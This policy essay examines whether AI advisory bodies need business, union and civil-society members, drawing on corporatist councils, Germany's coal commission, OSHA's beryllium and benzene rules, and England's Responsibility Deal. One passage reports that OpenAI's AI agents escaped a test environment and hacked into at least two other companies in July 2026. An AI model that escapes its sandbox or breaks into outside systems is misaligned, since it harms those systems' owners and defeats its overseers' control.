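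Norwegian governments also favour their own side when they pick members. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, matched more than 15,000 commission members with lists of election candidates and found that a quarter had party ties. When a party entered government, its members became more likely to get seats, especially just after the cabinet formed. Opposition parties kept seats roughly in proportion to their strength in parliament. Feinstein and Hemel found a similar pattern under US presidents. Since favouritism occurs even in Norway, which is known for neutral administration, some of it is probably hard to avoid anywhere.

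### Why employers walked out in Sweden

In the early 1990s, Sweden's main employers' federation gave up all its seats on public boards and committees because it had come to think they brought too little influence to be worth keeping. Christiansen and Rommetvedt (1999), in *From Corporatism to Lobbyism?*, found that lobbying had grown in Denmark and Norway as corporatist bodies declined. *Disrupted Exchange and Declining Corporatism* (2011) explains the decline as a failing exchange, in which governments and interest groups each had less control than before over what the other wanted.

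In *Retrenchment Without Liberalisation*, Bergh and Erlingsson (2025) credit Sweden's commissions with helping left and right agree on major economic reforms between 1980 and 2000. Governments appointed about 120 members of parliament a year to lead commissions in the 1970s but only about 50 a year in the 2010s, and they now give commissions more instructions. Bergh and Erlingsson list these changes and the decline of corporatism among seven tentative reasons why Sweden has become worse at reform.

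The dates fit the change in the commissions better than they fit the decline of corporatism. Employers walked out in the early 1990s, but by Bergh and Erlingsson's own account, Sweden kept reforming quickly for the rest of the decade. In 1993, a commission under the economist Assar Lindbeck made 113 proposals for dealing with the country's economic crisis. Agreement between political parties and good access to economists may have mattered more than seats for employers.

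### The Dutch council and its advice on AI

The Dutch Social and Economic Council (SER) has lasted much longer than most AI councils. A law created it in 1950 to advise the government and parliament, as SER's *AI en werk* (2025) explains. Employers' organisations hold a third of the seats and unions another third. The government appoints independent experts, known as Crown members, to the rest. They have usually included professors and the head of the central bank.

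Employers and unions can easily agree on a policy that benefits both of them and harms everyone else, such as a subsidy for their industry. A body with only those two sides would present the subsidy as a consensus. Crown members have no stake in the deal and know enough economics to work out who would pay for it, so they can object during the body's deliberations.

The government asked the SER how AI could raise productivity, how to protect the quality of work, and what to do about income and employment. In October 2024, the SER's *Voorlegger Tussentijdse bespreking Advies AI en werk in Raad* (2024) scheduled the advice for adoption by the council in the first quarter of 2025. The advice came out on 22 May, according to the SER's *Jaarverslag 2025*.

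The council made four main recommendations:

- invest in AI innovation and adoption;
- put decent work at the centre when employers introduce AI;
- keep training people to use it;
- prepare for its effects on the distribution of income.

The SER's advice was candid. The council wrote that nobody can predict AI's exact effect on work and warned against treating AI as a miracle cure. But the government had asked about jobs and productivity, so the recommendations have little to do with weapons or loss of control. Although unions had seats, the council still put investment and adoption first, much as Canada's business-heavy task force might have done. The unions' influence is easier to see in the recommendations on decent work and income.

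Five days later, the minister Dirk Beljaarts welcomed the advice in the lower house of parliament, partly because the council wanted the government to do more of what it was already doing and not to change course drastically (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The council may have been right, but advice like this is easy for a minister to accept. MPs still see the council as a useful place to bargain. In April 2026, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Patijn* (Kathmann and Patijn, 2026) proposed that the government consult the council, along with employers and workers, on AI plans for individual sectors.

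### Cleaner air and the climate

Environmental policy is a closer match to AI safety than wage policy is, because in both, companies profit from an activity that may harm people outside the bargain. *Institutions and Environmental Performance in Seventeen Western Democracies* (Scruggs 1999) found that, from the early 1970s onwards, corporatist countries had much better environmental results than countries where many small groups compete for influence. A follow-up, *Is There Really a Link Between Neo-Corporatism and Environmental Performance?* (Scruggs 2001), used slightly different data for 1980 to 1995, controlled for more rival explanations and reached the same conclusion.

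Olson's argument offers one explanation. A national employers' federation includes companies that suffer from dirty air and water as well as those that cause the pollution. It can also spread the cost of a clean-up and ensure that rivals face the same rule. But with only 17 countries, it is hard to separate the effects of corporatism from those of other things the Nordic countries share, such as generous welfare states.

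Countries could also look cleaner because they import goods whose production pollutes elsewhere. Jordán (2026), in *Varieties of capitalism and environmental performance*, reduced this problem by using a measure based on what people consume. Jordán still found that Northern European countries had done more than other Western ones since the 1980s to separate economic growth from environmental damage.

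The political scientist Matto Mildenberger is much less positive about corporatism in *Carbon Captured* (2020), which compares climate policy in Norway, Australia and the United States. Mildenberger argues that polluters have "double representation", through business associations on the right and unions in polluting industries on the left. Corporatist bodies give both a regular seat, so polluters keep their influence whichever party governs. In Mildenberger's account, corporatist countries may act early on climate change, but they tend to protect polluters from the cost. Norway, for example, introduced a carbon tax in 1991 but gave many energy-intensive manufacturers low rates or exemptions.

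Scruggs and Mildenberger can both be right, because they mostly studied different problems. A power station can fit a filter that removes sulphur and keep all its staff. Serious climate policy may close the power station, which gives both its owners and its workers a reason to oppose the policy. Corporatist bargaining should therefore work better for rules that make an industry change its methods than for rules that make it shrink. In AI, a testing requirement is more like the filter, and a long pause in training new models is more like the closure.

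### Germany's coal commission

In June 2018 the German government appointed a commission to plan the end of coal power. Its 28 voting members came from business and energy associations, unions, environmental groups, universities and the mining regions. RWE and LEAG, the main producers of lignite, an especially polluting type of coal, had no seats of their own. The mandate required the commission to propose an end date, so members could debate only when coal power would end.

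They reached a deal in January 2019, and 27 of the 28 voted for it. The one member who voted against it represented villages in eastern Germany threatened by mining. Coal capacity would fall from more than 40 gigawatts to about 30 by 2022 and 17 by 2030, and the last plant would close by 2038. That date could move forward to 2035 after a review in 2032. Environmental groups accepted the deal but put on record that 2038 was too late.

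Almost every side got something from Germany's coal commission, and taxpayers paid for most of it. The commission proposed €40 billion for the mining regions over about 20 years. Roughly 20,000 people worked directly in lignite, so this came to about €2 million per job, although the money was meant for whole regions. When parliament passed the coal law in July 2020, the lignite companies were also due €4.35 billion in compensation. Several former commission members complained that the government had broken the deal by closing lignite plants too late. A new coal plant, Datteln 4, also opened in 2020 despite the commission's advice.

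The 2038 date soon looked too cautious. The EU price of a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from about €25 in early 2019 to around €80 in 2022, which made coal much less profitable. In October 2022, RWE agreed with the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years early. The commission played no part in this agreement, and the eastern plants kept their 2038 deadline.

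Britain closed its last coal power station in September 2024 without such a commission, helped by a carbon tax introduced in 2013. But Britain had already lost most of its mines, so there were far fewer workers to oppose the closures. The German commission's main achievement was getting unions, employers and most environmental groups to support closures they had fought over for years. It was much worse at setting the right date or a fair price, because none of its members had a strong reason to protect taxpayers.

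### Could AI developers bargain like this?

Frontier developers are narrow organisations in Olson's sense. Their staff would suffer in a global catastrophe too, but their share of the harm would be tiny compared with their share of the profit from a risky release. A national employers' federation is broader, because it includes banks, hospitals and manufacturers that could lose a great deal from an AI-driven cyberattack. Such a federation might represent business on an AI council better than the developers would, although the Dutch advice suggests it would also push for fast adoption.

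Developers have no organisation that can bind them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, but it can't order a member to delay a release. Governments can partly get around this because there are so few developers that they can make an agreement with each one, as Germany did with RWE. Companies that stay outside are a harder problem. A national wage agreement survives if a few small employers ignore it, but a safety agreement may fail if a single company publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

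Companies also need a reason to keep bargaining. Swedish employers left their boards when the seats no longer seemed worth the effort, and AI companies have even better alternatives. Executives who can call the president, as some did before the cancelled signing in May 2026, have little reason to make concessions on a council. Governments also haven't offered them much continuity: the Homeland Security board lasted less than a year.

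The "shadow of hierarchy", the threat that government will impose rules if negotiations fail, is stronger in Europe than in the United States because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the EU's code of practice. A company that opposes a federal law on frontier AI benefits whenever talks in Washington fail, although state laws such as California's SB 53 provide some pressure. To get a real bargain, the federal government would have to show that it was prepared to legislate without developers' agreement.

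Corporatist bodies are also slow. Germany took two years to go from appointing its coal commission to passing a law, which was tolerable because coal plants run for decades and their emissions were known. The Dutch council published an early version of its AI advice before the members' parliament of the FNV union federation could decide on it. Such consultation makes a federation's promises credible, but several new models may appear while it goes on. Dassen, a Dutch member of parliament, warns in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* that AI is developing far faster than laws and institutions can follow. An AI bargain would have a better chance of lasting if it settled who must test models and who pays for accidents, and left the choice of tests to technical staff who could change them within weeks.

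The easiest feature to copy is the Dutch council's practice of giving a third of its seats to independent members. It doesn't depend on strong federations, and a government could add such members to an existing AI council at its next round of appointments. They would need to have no financial ties to developers, and they would need access to confidential test results to tell when the other members were wrong.

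Few employees of frontier developers belong to a union, so the usual counterpart to employers is mostly missing. Unions in other industries could take labour's seats, and many of their members have reason to worry about losing work to AI. But construction workers earn good wages building data centres, so their unions may side with the developers on how fast to expand. Mildenberger found this kind of alliance in climate policy.

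## What is lost when labour has no seat?

Canada's National Council on AI has no union member, and President Trump's first appointees to his science council included none. A union could bring such a body knowledge of how AI systems fail in daily use, an interest opposed to the employer's on some questions, and the consent of the people who must carry out a policy. Advice on jobs and working conditions needs all three. For advice on catastrophic risk, the staff of AI developers matter much more than most unions do.

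People who use a system every day notice faults that its maker missed. A nurse may know that colleagues ignore an AI alert because it is usually wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the TUC, Britain's main union federation, told a parliamentary committee that its 47 member unions give it practical expertise from across the economy. This knowledge is relevant to catastrophic risk where AI helps to run something like a power grid, but officials can't use it to judge whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon.

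Unions and employers want different things on layoffs, pay and surveillance at work, so each has reason to find evidence the other would leave out. Union members have roughly the same stake in catastrophic risk as everyone else, but a union that fears for its members' jobs may welcome slower AI development, which no AI company on a council has a business reason to argue for. The union would still be a weak check on developers, because the critic in Krishna and Morgan's model has to know how great the danger is, and a union is unlikely to know this.

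Workers' consent matters because a rule can fail if they don't follow it. A law might require a person to review every AI decision on a benefit claim, but the review does little good if the reviewer has 20 seconds per claim or gets into trouble for disagreeing. A union can warn officials about this and bargain for more review time. The people who would have to carry out a safety rule for frontier models are mostly engineers at a few developers.

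### The beryllium standard

Workplace safety has a much longer record of labour involvement than AI does. One of its best-known successes concerns beryllium, a light, strong metal used in aircraft, weapons and electronics. Its dust can cause lung cancer and an incurable lung disease.

In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a limit of 2 micrograms of beryllium per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. In 1975 it proposed halving the limit. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the beryllium industry and the departments of defence and energy fought the proposal, and OSHA never finalised it. A union petitioned for an emergency standard in 1999 and again in 2001, but OSHA told its staff to collect more research instead.

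The United Steelworkers and Materion, the only American producer of pure beryllium, then spent two years writing a standard themselves. They sent OSHA the full text in February 2012, a month after the agency moved beryllium to its list of "long-term actions". Their draft would have cut the limit by 90%, to 0.2 micrograms, and added rules on dust controls, air monitoring, training and medical checks.

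Materion and the Steelworkers both wanted a binding rule. A Materion executive told Johnson, in *‘Ready-made formula’*, that the standard should have "the force of law behind it". James Frederick of the Steelworkers said that voluntary measures fail because "not everyone chooses to volunteer". Materion had already developed a safety programme with a federal research institute over 13 years, so a law would mostly make other employers catch up.

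OSHA published a similar proposal in August 2015. Its head, David Michaels, said the agency had already been working on a standard but that the joint draft gave the work "new momentum" (The Synergist, 2015). The final rule followed in January 2017, almost five years after the joint draft. It set the eight-hour limit at 0.2 micrograms and added a 15-minute limit of 2 micrograms. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium* (2017) estimated that the rule would eventually prevent 90 deaths and 46 new cases of the lung disease a year, at an annual cost of about $74 million.

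The joint draft also helped OSHA show that employers could meet the limit, as the law requires. Materion's plants include some of the processes in which beryllium dust is hardest to control, so once Materion had agreed to 0.2 micrograms, other companies would have found it difficult to call that limit impossible. OSHA cited the agreement as support for its finding that the limit was feasible.

The bargain was less good for people outside it. The joint draft didn't cover construction sites or shipyards, where workers blast surfaces clean with coal slag containing traces of beryllium. OSHA found that the blasters' exposure averaged 2.18 micrograms, above even the old limit, and reached 66.5. Doctors, campaigners and several unions asked the agency to include these workers. The Steelworkers supported them, but Materion argued that existing rules were enough. OSHA sided with the unions and wrote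 a separate standard for each industry.

The workers the joint draft left out were also the first to face a rollback. In June 2017, under a new president, OSHA proposed to keep the exposure limits for construction and shipyard workers but revoke their other protections (OSHA, 2019). It eventually revised those protections instead of abolishing them.

OSHA accepted that 0.2 micrograms still left a significant risk. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wanted 0.1, as did unions for car and construction workers. OSHA said it couldn't show that employers could meet 0.1 in all the affected industries. The Steelworkers supported the 0.2 they had negotiated, and because they had just signed a joint draft, they were in a poor position to ask for 0.1.

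### Talks that stalled

Michael Wright, who led the Steelworkers' work on beryllium, had also taken part in an earlier, failed negotiation over benzene, a chemical in petrol that causes leukaemia. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit of 1 part per million because the agency hadn't shown that exposures below the old limit of 10 posed a significant risk. Three years later OSHA invited unions and industry to negotiate a replacement.

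Caldart and Ashford (1998), in *Negotiation as a Means of Developing and Implementing Occupational Health and Safety Policy*, describe how far apart companies were on a benzene limit. Rubber makers already met a limit of 1, oil and chemical companies wanted 2, and steelmakers were struggling to meet 10. The unions insisted on 1. Oil companies also feared that if the government declared benzene dangerous at a given level, people exposed to that much would sue them.

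Wright thought the talks were going well until C. Boyden Gray, who worked for Vice President George Bush, assured both sides that the administration wouldn't approve a benzene rule they disliked. Industry took this to mean that there didn't have to be a rule at all, and lost interest. This is one negotiator's memory of events more than a decade earlier, but it fits Scharpf's idea of a "shadow of hierarchy", because companies had little reason to compromise once they no longer expected the government to act without them.

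The Steelworkers and others then sued OSHA for failing to act. In 1987 the agency set the limit at 1 part per million, the figure the Court had rejected, but this time with much better evidence. Labour won the limit it wanted through a lawsuit and new research, after the negotiation had failed.

Caldart and Ashford studied three other OSHA limits that companies and unions had negotiated, and concluded that ordinary rulemaking could have protected workers at least as well. For formaldehyde, the two sides agreed on 0.75 parts per million even though OSHA had found 0.5 feasible. Four cases, all from before the beryllium agreement, aren't enough to settle whether bargaining works in general, but they are a reason not to assume that a joint proposal is the best workers could have got.

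One of the four dealt with MDA, a chemical in paints and coatings. Its negotiators did report a benefit that an AI council would want, access to other members' unpublished data. These talks were easier than those on benzene because only about 400 workers were exposed and compliance was cheap. The Environmental Protection Agency had also said it would regulate MDA if OSHA didn't.

### Do safety committees prevent injuries?

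Many workplaces have joint safety committees of managers and workers. The table compares injury rates in workplaces with and without such committees or unions.

| Setting | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British private manufacturing, 1990 | Joint committee whose worker members are all union appointees, against management alone | About 4.9 injuries per 1,000 workers, against 10.6 |
| British private manufacturing, 1990 | Joint committee without union representation, against management alone | About 5.7 injuries per 1,000 workers, against 10.6 |
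| Pennsylvania firms, 1996–2006 | Certified joint committee, against none | No greater fall in injuries |
| Ontario construction, 2012–2018 | Union firms, against non-union firms | 25% fewer injuries |
| US coal mines, 1993–2010 | Union mines, against non-union mines | 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths |

The British figures are estimates from a statistical model. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having a committee at all, and union appointments seem to have prevented less than one additional injury per 1,000 workers. But employers who set up committees may already care more about safety, so some of the benefit may not be due to the committees.

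*The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) offers a better test because it followed firms over time. Pennsylvania gives employers with a certified joint committee a 5% discount on injury insurance, but the study found that injuries fell no faster at these firms than at others. Firms that followed the programme's rules well seem to have done better, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*. The discount may attract employers who want the money and hold the meetings as a formality. Joint committees also usually have no power to change equipment or working methods, so they depend on managers who are willing to act.

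The results for unions are stronger. The Ontario figure comes from HR Reporter's *How does unionization make a difference with workplace safety?* The researchers found the largest effect in firms with 50 or more employees but could not say what caused it. IWH's *Union firms have lower lost-time claim rates* suggests that training and safety clauses in union contracts may help, and that unionized workers may feel freer to refuse dangerous jobs.

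Different reporting habits are unlikely to explain the union advantage, partly because deaths are very hard to hide. OHS Canada notes that union mines had more claims for less serious injuries, and that an earlier Ontario study found a similar pattern in construction. Unionised workers probably report more of their minor injuries, which would make union workplaces look more dangerous than they are.

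These studies cover hazards that workers can see, such as a loose mine roof, and that injure people often enough to be counted. Most workers never see the tests of a frontier model, and a catastrophe may come without smaller warnings first. The evidence therefore applies fairly well to AI's effects on working conditions but poorly to catastrophic risk. The finding that transfers best is that people report more problems when they are less likely to lose their jobs for it.

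### The people who build the models

Employees of frontier developers may know about a failed test or a skipped safeguard that an executive on a council would not volunteer. But many also own shares in their employer, so they gain from fast releases, whereas steelworkers do not gain from exposure to beryllium dust.

Employees can have great power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. A share sale was pending at the time that would have let staff cash in some of their shares. Employees therefore cannot be assumed to side with whoever is trying to restrain the company.

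Staff took a different position in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and smaller developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

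The letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other senior executives signed it. In a response quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to the tools for doing so.

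The signatures are good evidence that many people who know the technology are concerned about the speed of AI progress. They are weaker evidence of a disagreement with management, because signing a letter alongside the chief executive carries little risk. The letter also did not need to reveal anything new about a particular model to make its case. An earlier letter, on military AI, is better evidence of where staff and employers differ. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were said to be negotiating with the military at the time.

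An employee who passes on details takes a much larger risk than one who signs a letter. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

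The researchers disagree. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July hacking incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure advanced models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

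Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI did not say what information the three researchers had mishandled. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, especially of material that could help attackers. But without more detail, other employees can't tell what they are allowed to share, so the cautious ones will hold back even permissible information. The three researchers warned of this effect, which could arise even if OpenAI was entirely justified.

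California's SB 53 covers only part of this problem. It protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a serious danger, but not those who tell only METR or a typical advisory council. A researcher who represents a company on a council also needs the company's permission to speak, so officials are unlikely to get much candour from representatives chosen by their employers.

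### AI bodies with union members

In January 2026 the British government launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit, which studies how AI affects the economy and jobs. Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, reports that the unit's expert panel includes people from business and unions. One is Mike Clancy, head of Prospect, a union that represents many engineers and scientists. According to IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026), the unit is meant to advise the government on when new policies are needed. The unit covers the labour market, while a separate government body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The panel therefore gives British unions a voice on jobs, but no say over how the government tests for catastrophic risk.

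Australia brought union leaders and business groups together at an economic roundtable in August 2025. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted employers to reach agreements with their staff before introducing AI. The unions were heard but did not win binding rules. The government's National AI Plan, published that December, relied mainly on existing laws and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI.

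Singapore's government uses tripartism more for training. It subsidises company committees in which unions and managers plan retraining and new technology together, and added about S$200 million to the scheme in 2025. The scheme gives workers practical help, but it assumes that companies will adopt the technology and leaves little room to ask whether they should.

South Korea has a permanent tripartite council, but one of the country's two large union federations has stayed out of it since 1999. The other suspended its participation after the president declared martial law in December 2024. Reserving seats for labour can't secure workers' consent when their unions refuse to take part.

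Advisory bodies with union members seem to give more attention to working life. The Dutch Social and Economic Council's advice covered decent work and income, while the US Homeland Security board's framework dealt with attacks and system failures. But the two governments asked these bodies about different subjects, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the members.

A union seat has no similar link with advice on catastrophic risk. California's working group had no union leader, yet it covered that subject better than most. It also called for legal protection of employees who raise concerns, which shows that a body without a union seat can still look after the workers whose knowledge matters most for frontier safety.

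### Do unions know enough, and whom do they protect?

Most union officials couldn't judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge is sound, but they can hire or borrow expertise, as other non-specialists do. The TUC drafted an AI bill in 2024 with advice from the industry association techUK, the Alan Turing Institute and the British computing society BCS, according to *TUC: UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*. The bill would require employers to consult unions about high-risk AI and would give workers the right to have a person review decisions about them. Outside advice is a good answer to the objection that unions lack expertise when the subject is workplace rules, but a weaker one for frontier models, because even an excellent outside adviser can't assess tests that a developer keeps secret.

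Unions may also protect their own members even when this harms other people. A union could present a limit on AI as a safety measure when its main purpose is to save jobs. A union whose members build data centres may have a motive to oppose such limits, as in Mildenberger's double representation. These motives do not make the advice worthless, but officials should know which members stand to gain from it.

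The beryllium case suggests that the choice of union matters. The Steelworkers knew the industry best and got a company to agree to a much stricter limit, but they settled for 0.2 micrograms. The AFL-CIO, which speaks for workers in many industries, asked for 0.1. If a council has room for only one labour member, a broad federation is less likely than a single union to trade away the safety of workers elsewhere. The federation would still need advice from people who have worked inside a frontier developer, because its own members lack that knowledge.

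## What is lost when civil society has no seat?

Unions represent workers, but AI can also harm people outside work, such as a tenant rejected by a screening program or a patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack. Civil society groups, non-profits that speak for causes or affected people, offer to represent them. The most detailed case for including these groups comes from research on how officials enforce rules. In that research, a seat is only one of three rights a group would need.

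### Why regulators need a third party

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) treats enforcement as a game between officials and a company, using a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. Officials can trust the company to find its own way to cut sulphur emissions, or they can insist that it follow every rule. The company can make an honest effort or evade. The table shows the sulphur removed each year and the company's costs.

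| | Officials trust the company | Officials insist on every rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company makes an honest effort | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single encounter, whatever the other side does, officials remove 25 more tons by insisting on every rule, and the company saves $1 million by evading. If both do so, 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than trust and honest effort. Officials who expect to meet the company again can do better by trusting it until it evades and then enforcing strictly until it stops, so that evasion no longer pays.

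Regular meetings also make it easier to collude. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite co-wrote, found that those least inclined to prosecute tended to oversee a few companies in one industry and to send the same inspectors each time. Either healthy cooperation or capture could explain that pattern. Agencies can rotate their inspectors to prevent collusion, but then they lose the trust that regular meetings build.

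Even modest sympathy for a company can stop an official from enforcing the rules. Suppose each ton of sulphur removed is worth $40,000 to the public. Strict enforcement against an evasive company would remove 25 more tons, worth $1 million, but would cost the company $2 million. An official who gives the company's costs more than half the weight of the public's benefits will let the evasion pass, and a company that knows this will keep evading. The same sympathy also stops the official from making an honest company spend another $2 million to remove 25 more tons. Ayres and Braithwaite want to keep this restraint toward honest companies, so they look for someone else who can punish evasion.

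Under public-interest tripartism, an outside group would see everything the officials see, take part in their negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. If officials overlooked evasion, the group could go to court, so the company would have to win over the group too. With five such groups, each as expensive to win over as the agency, collusion would cost six times as much for no extra profit, and some campaigners would refuse at any price.

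A company could still capture the group, and appointing a second group to watch the first would not solve this, because the company could capture that one too. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead make it easy for the group to lose its seat. Rival groups could compete for it, members could vote out their representative, and all members could see the information needed to spot a bad deal. One of the two authors had led an Australian consumer federation that placed representatives on government committees and required them to write reports. Few consumers read the reports, but former representatives did, which occasionally led to a representative's removal.

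The opposite danger is a group that attacks honest companies, perhaps because a fight brings in more donations than a quiet agreement. Withholding information from groups makes this more likely. In the pollution example, a group that can't tell whether the company is evading will always demand strict enforcement, because that removes 25 more tons whether or not the company is evading. Scholz found that US states with more labour involvement enforced workplace safety rules less effectively. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement would produce more complaints.

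This is all theory, and its creators called for practical trials to find out where it holds. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique, argues that they don't take the subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough, and doubts that their reforms would make regulation better serve the general welfare.

AI advisory bodies give outside groups far less power than tripartism would. The civil rights leaders on the US Homeland Security board had seats, but they couldn't sue a developer for ignoring a voluntary framework. Ayres and Braithwaite also designed tripartism for enforcing settled rules. They thought a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new rules, which is mostly what advisory bodies help with.

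California's SB 53 is a better fit because it contains rules to enforce. At present only the state's attorney general can sue under it, and the public can't see the incident reports that developers file. An outside group is therefore unlikely to notice if officials fail to enforce the law against a developer, and the law gives it no power to respond.

### What companies and their critics asked for

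In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI Action Plan and received 10,068. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) classified the comments with a language model and read 45 closely. The companies among those 45 wrote mostly about American leadership, energy and computing infrastructure, and the burden of differing state laws. The table compares some of their requests with those of rights groups and academics.

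| Subject | Technology companies and investors | Rights groups and academics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | Anthropic wanted compulsory tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks | Not a main theme |
| Discrimination | Rarely mentioned; IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory outside audits | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable bias audits |
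| People harmed by AI | True Ventures, an investor, opposed making developers pay for harms further down the line | A committee of computer scientists wanted records that would let people trace how a system reached a decision |
| Government use of AI | Microsoft and Amazon wanted more AI in defence and classified work | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted public comment before agencies bought AI |
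| State laws | Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted federal law to override them | Generally welcomed local experiments |

A council made up only of technology companies would probably have neglected discrimination and the rights of people whom AI systems harm. But non-profits don't automatically raise every danger companies ignore. In the answers Carvão and colleagues describe, a developer made the clearest call for testing against catastrophic misuse. Anthropic also warned that the theft of a single frontier model could undermine US export controls. The rights groups understood safety mainly as fair treatment and public accountability.

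This contrast may be too sharp. The 45 answers included one from the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risk, but the paper doesn't describe what the Center asked for.

The totals for all comments are less informative about non-profits. Carvão and colleagues count 9,318 comments as "civil society", but this group includes private individuals, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry, such as JPMorgan, alongside non-profits like the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Of these comments, 463 contained no detailed proposals and were mostly hostile to AI, often because their writers regarded training on artists' work as theft. An advisory body whose members all want faster adoption is unlikely to hear that view from them.

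It is hard to know how much a seat would have changed. In July 2025 the White House published a plan that included government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, which was close to what Anthropic had asked for. In the same plan, the White House told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. The administration had opposed diversity programmes from its first day, so civil rights groups would probably have lost that argument even with seats. Many groups backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The AI Now Institute lists a teachers' union, racial justice groups and climate campaigners among the members of the coalition behind it.

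Civil society is too broad a category for one appointee to represent on a frontier AI advisory body. A civil rights lawyer would improve the body's coverage of discrimination but might add nothing on biological weapons. A specialist in catastrophic risk could help with biological weapons but leave the gap on discrimination.

### The health groups that walked out

Critics sometimes decide a seat isn't worth having. In March 2011 the government launched England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which invited companies to make voluntary pledges on alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, said it would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

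Six organisations publicly withdrew their support before the launch: the British Medical Association, the Royal College of Physicians, Alcohol Concern, the Institute of Alcohol Studies and two groups concerned with liver disease. They objected that the process put industry's interests ahead of public health. Other health groups never joined because they didn't want to take part in agreements that gave industry a large say in policy.

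*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) brought together the results of an independent evaluation of the deal. By September 2013, 16 of the 21 members of the group overseeing the deal came from industry and two came from non-profits. Alcohol companies and their trade associations supplied 11 of the 15 members, including the chair, of the alcohol network, which drew up the pledges on drinking.

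The pledges focused heavily on giving consumers information. Research suggested that price changes, marketing limits and less sugar would do more for people's diets, but the food pledges didn't reflect this. Companies also had little reason to volunteer for measures that would reduce their sales.

The evaluators then asked how much of this activity was new. In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) used organisations' published plans and progress reports to judge whether each physical activity pledge had prompted actions that would not otherwise have happened. The evaluation of the whole deal found that most actions appeared to be under way already.

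| Subject of pledges | Share of actions that the deal may have prompted |
| --- | --- |
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

These percentages are judgments based on patchy reports, and the evaluators had no comparison group. But the companies' own accounts support the figures. A participant in one case study said that "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering".

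The health groups left in protest at industry influence that already existed, so their walkout can't be the main cause of the weak pledges, though it probably made matters worse. Knai and colleagues describe a cycle in which industry's control discouraged health experts from taking part, and their absence strengthened that control. If the six organisations had stayed, they could have asked, for every pledge, what the company would do that it wasn't already doing. But they would also have lent the reputation of Britain's doctors to measures they expected to fail. They were a small minority with little prospect of stopping a weak pledge, so they had good reason to leave.

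The voluntary accord that President Trump signed with six companies in September 2026 involves a similar risk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists no civil society group among the signatories. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". If one of them were an outside critic, that person could usefully start by finding out which of the promised controls and audits each company already had.

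### Who pays the critics?

Governments often respond to complaints about balance by adding one or two public representatives. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has done this for decades, usually with one patient representative and one consumer representative on each panel. Kanter and Mankowitz traced these representatives' links to advocacy groups for 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received drug-company money that year. At 11%, a representative's group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

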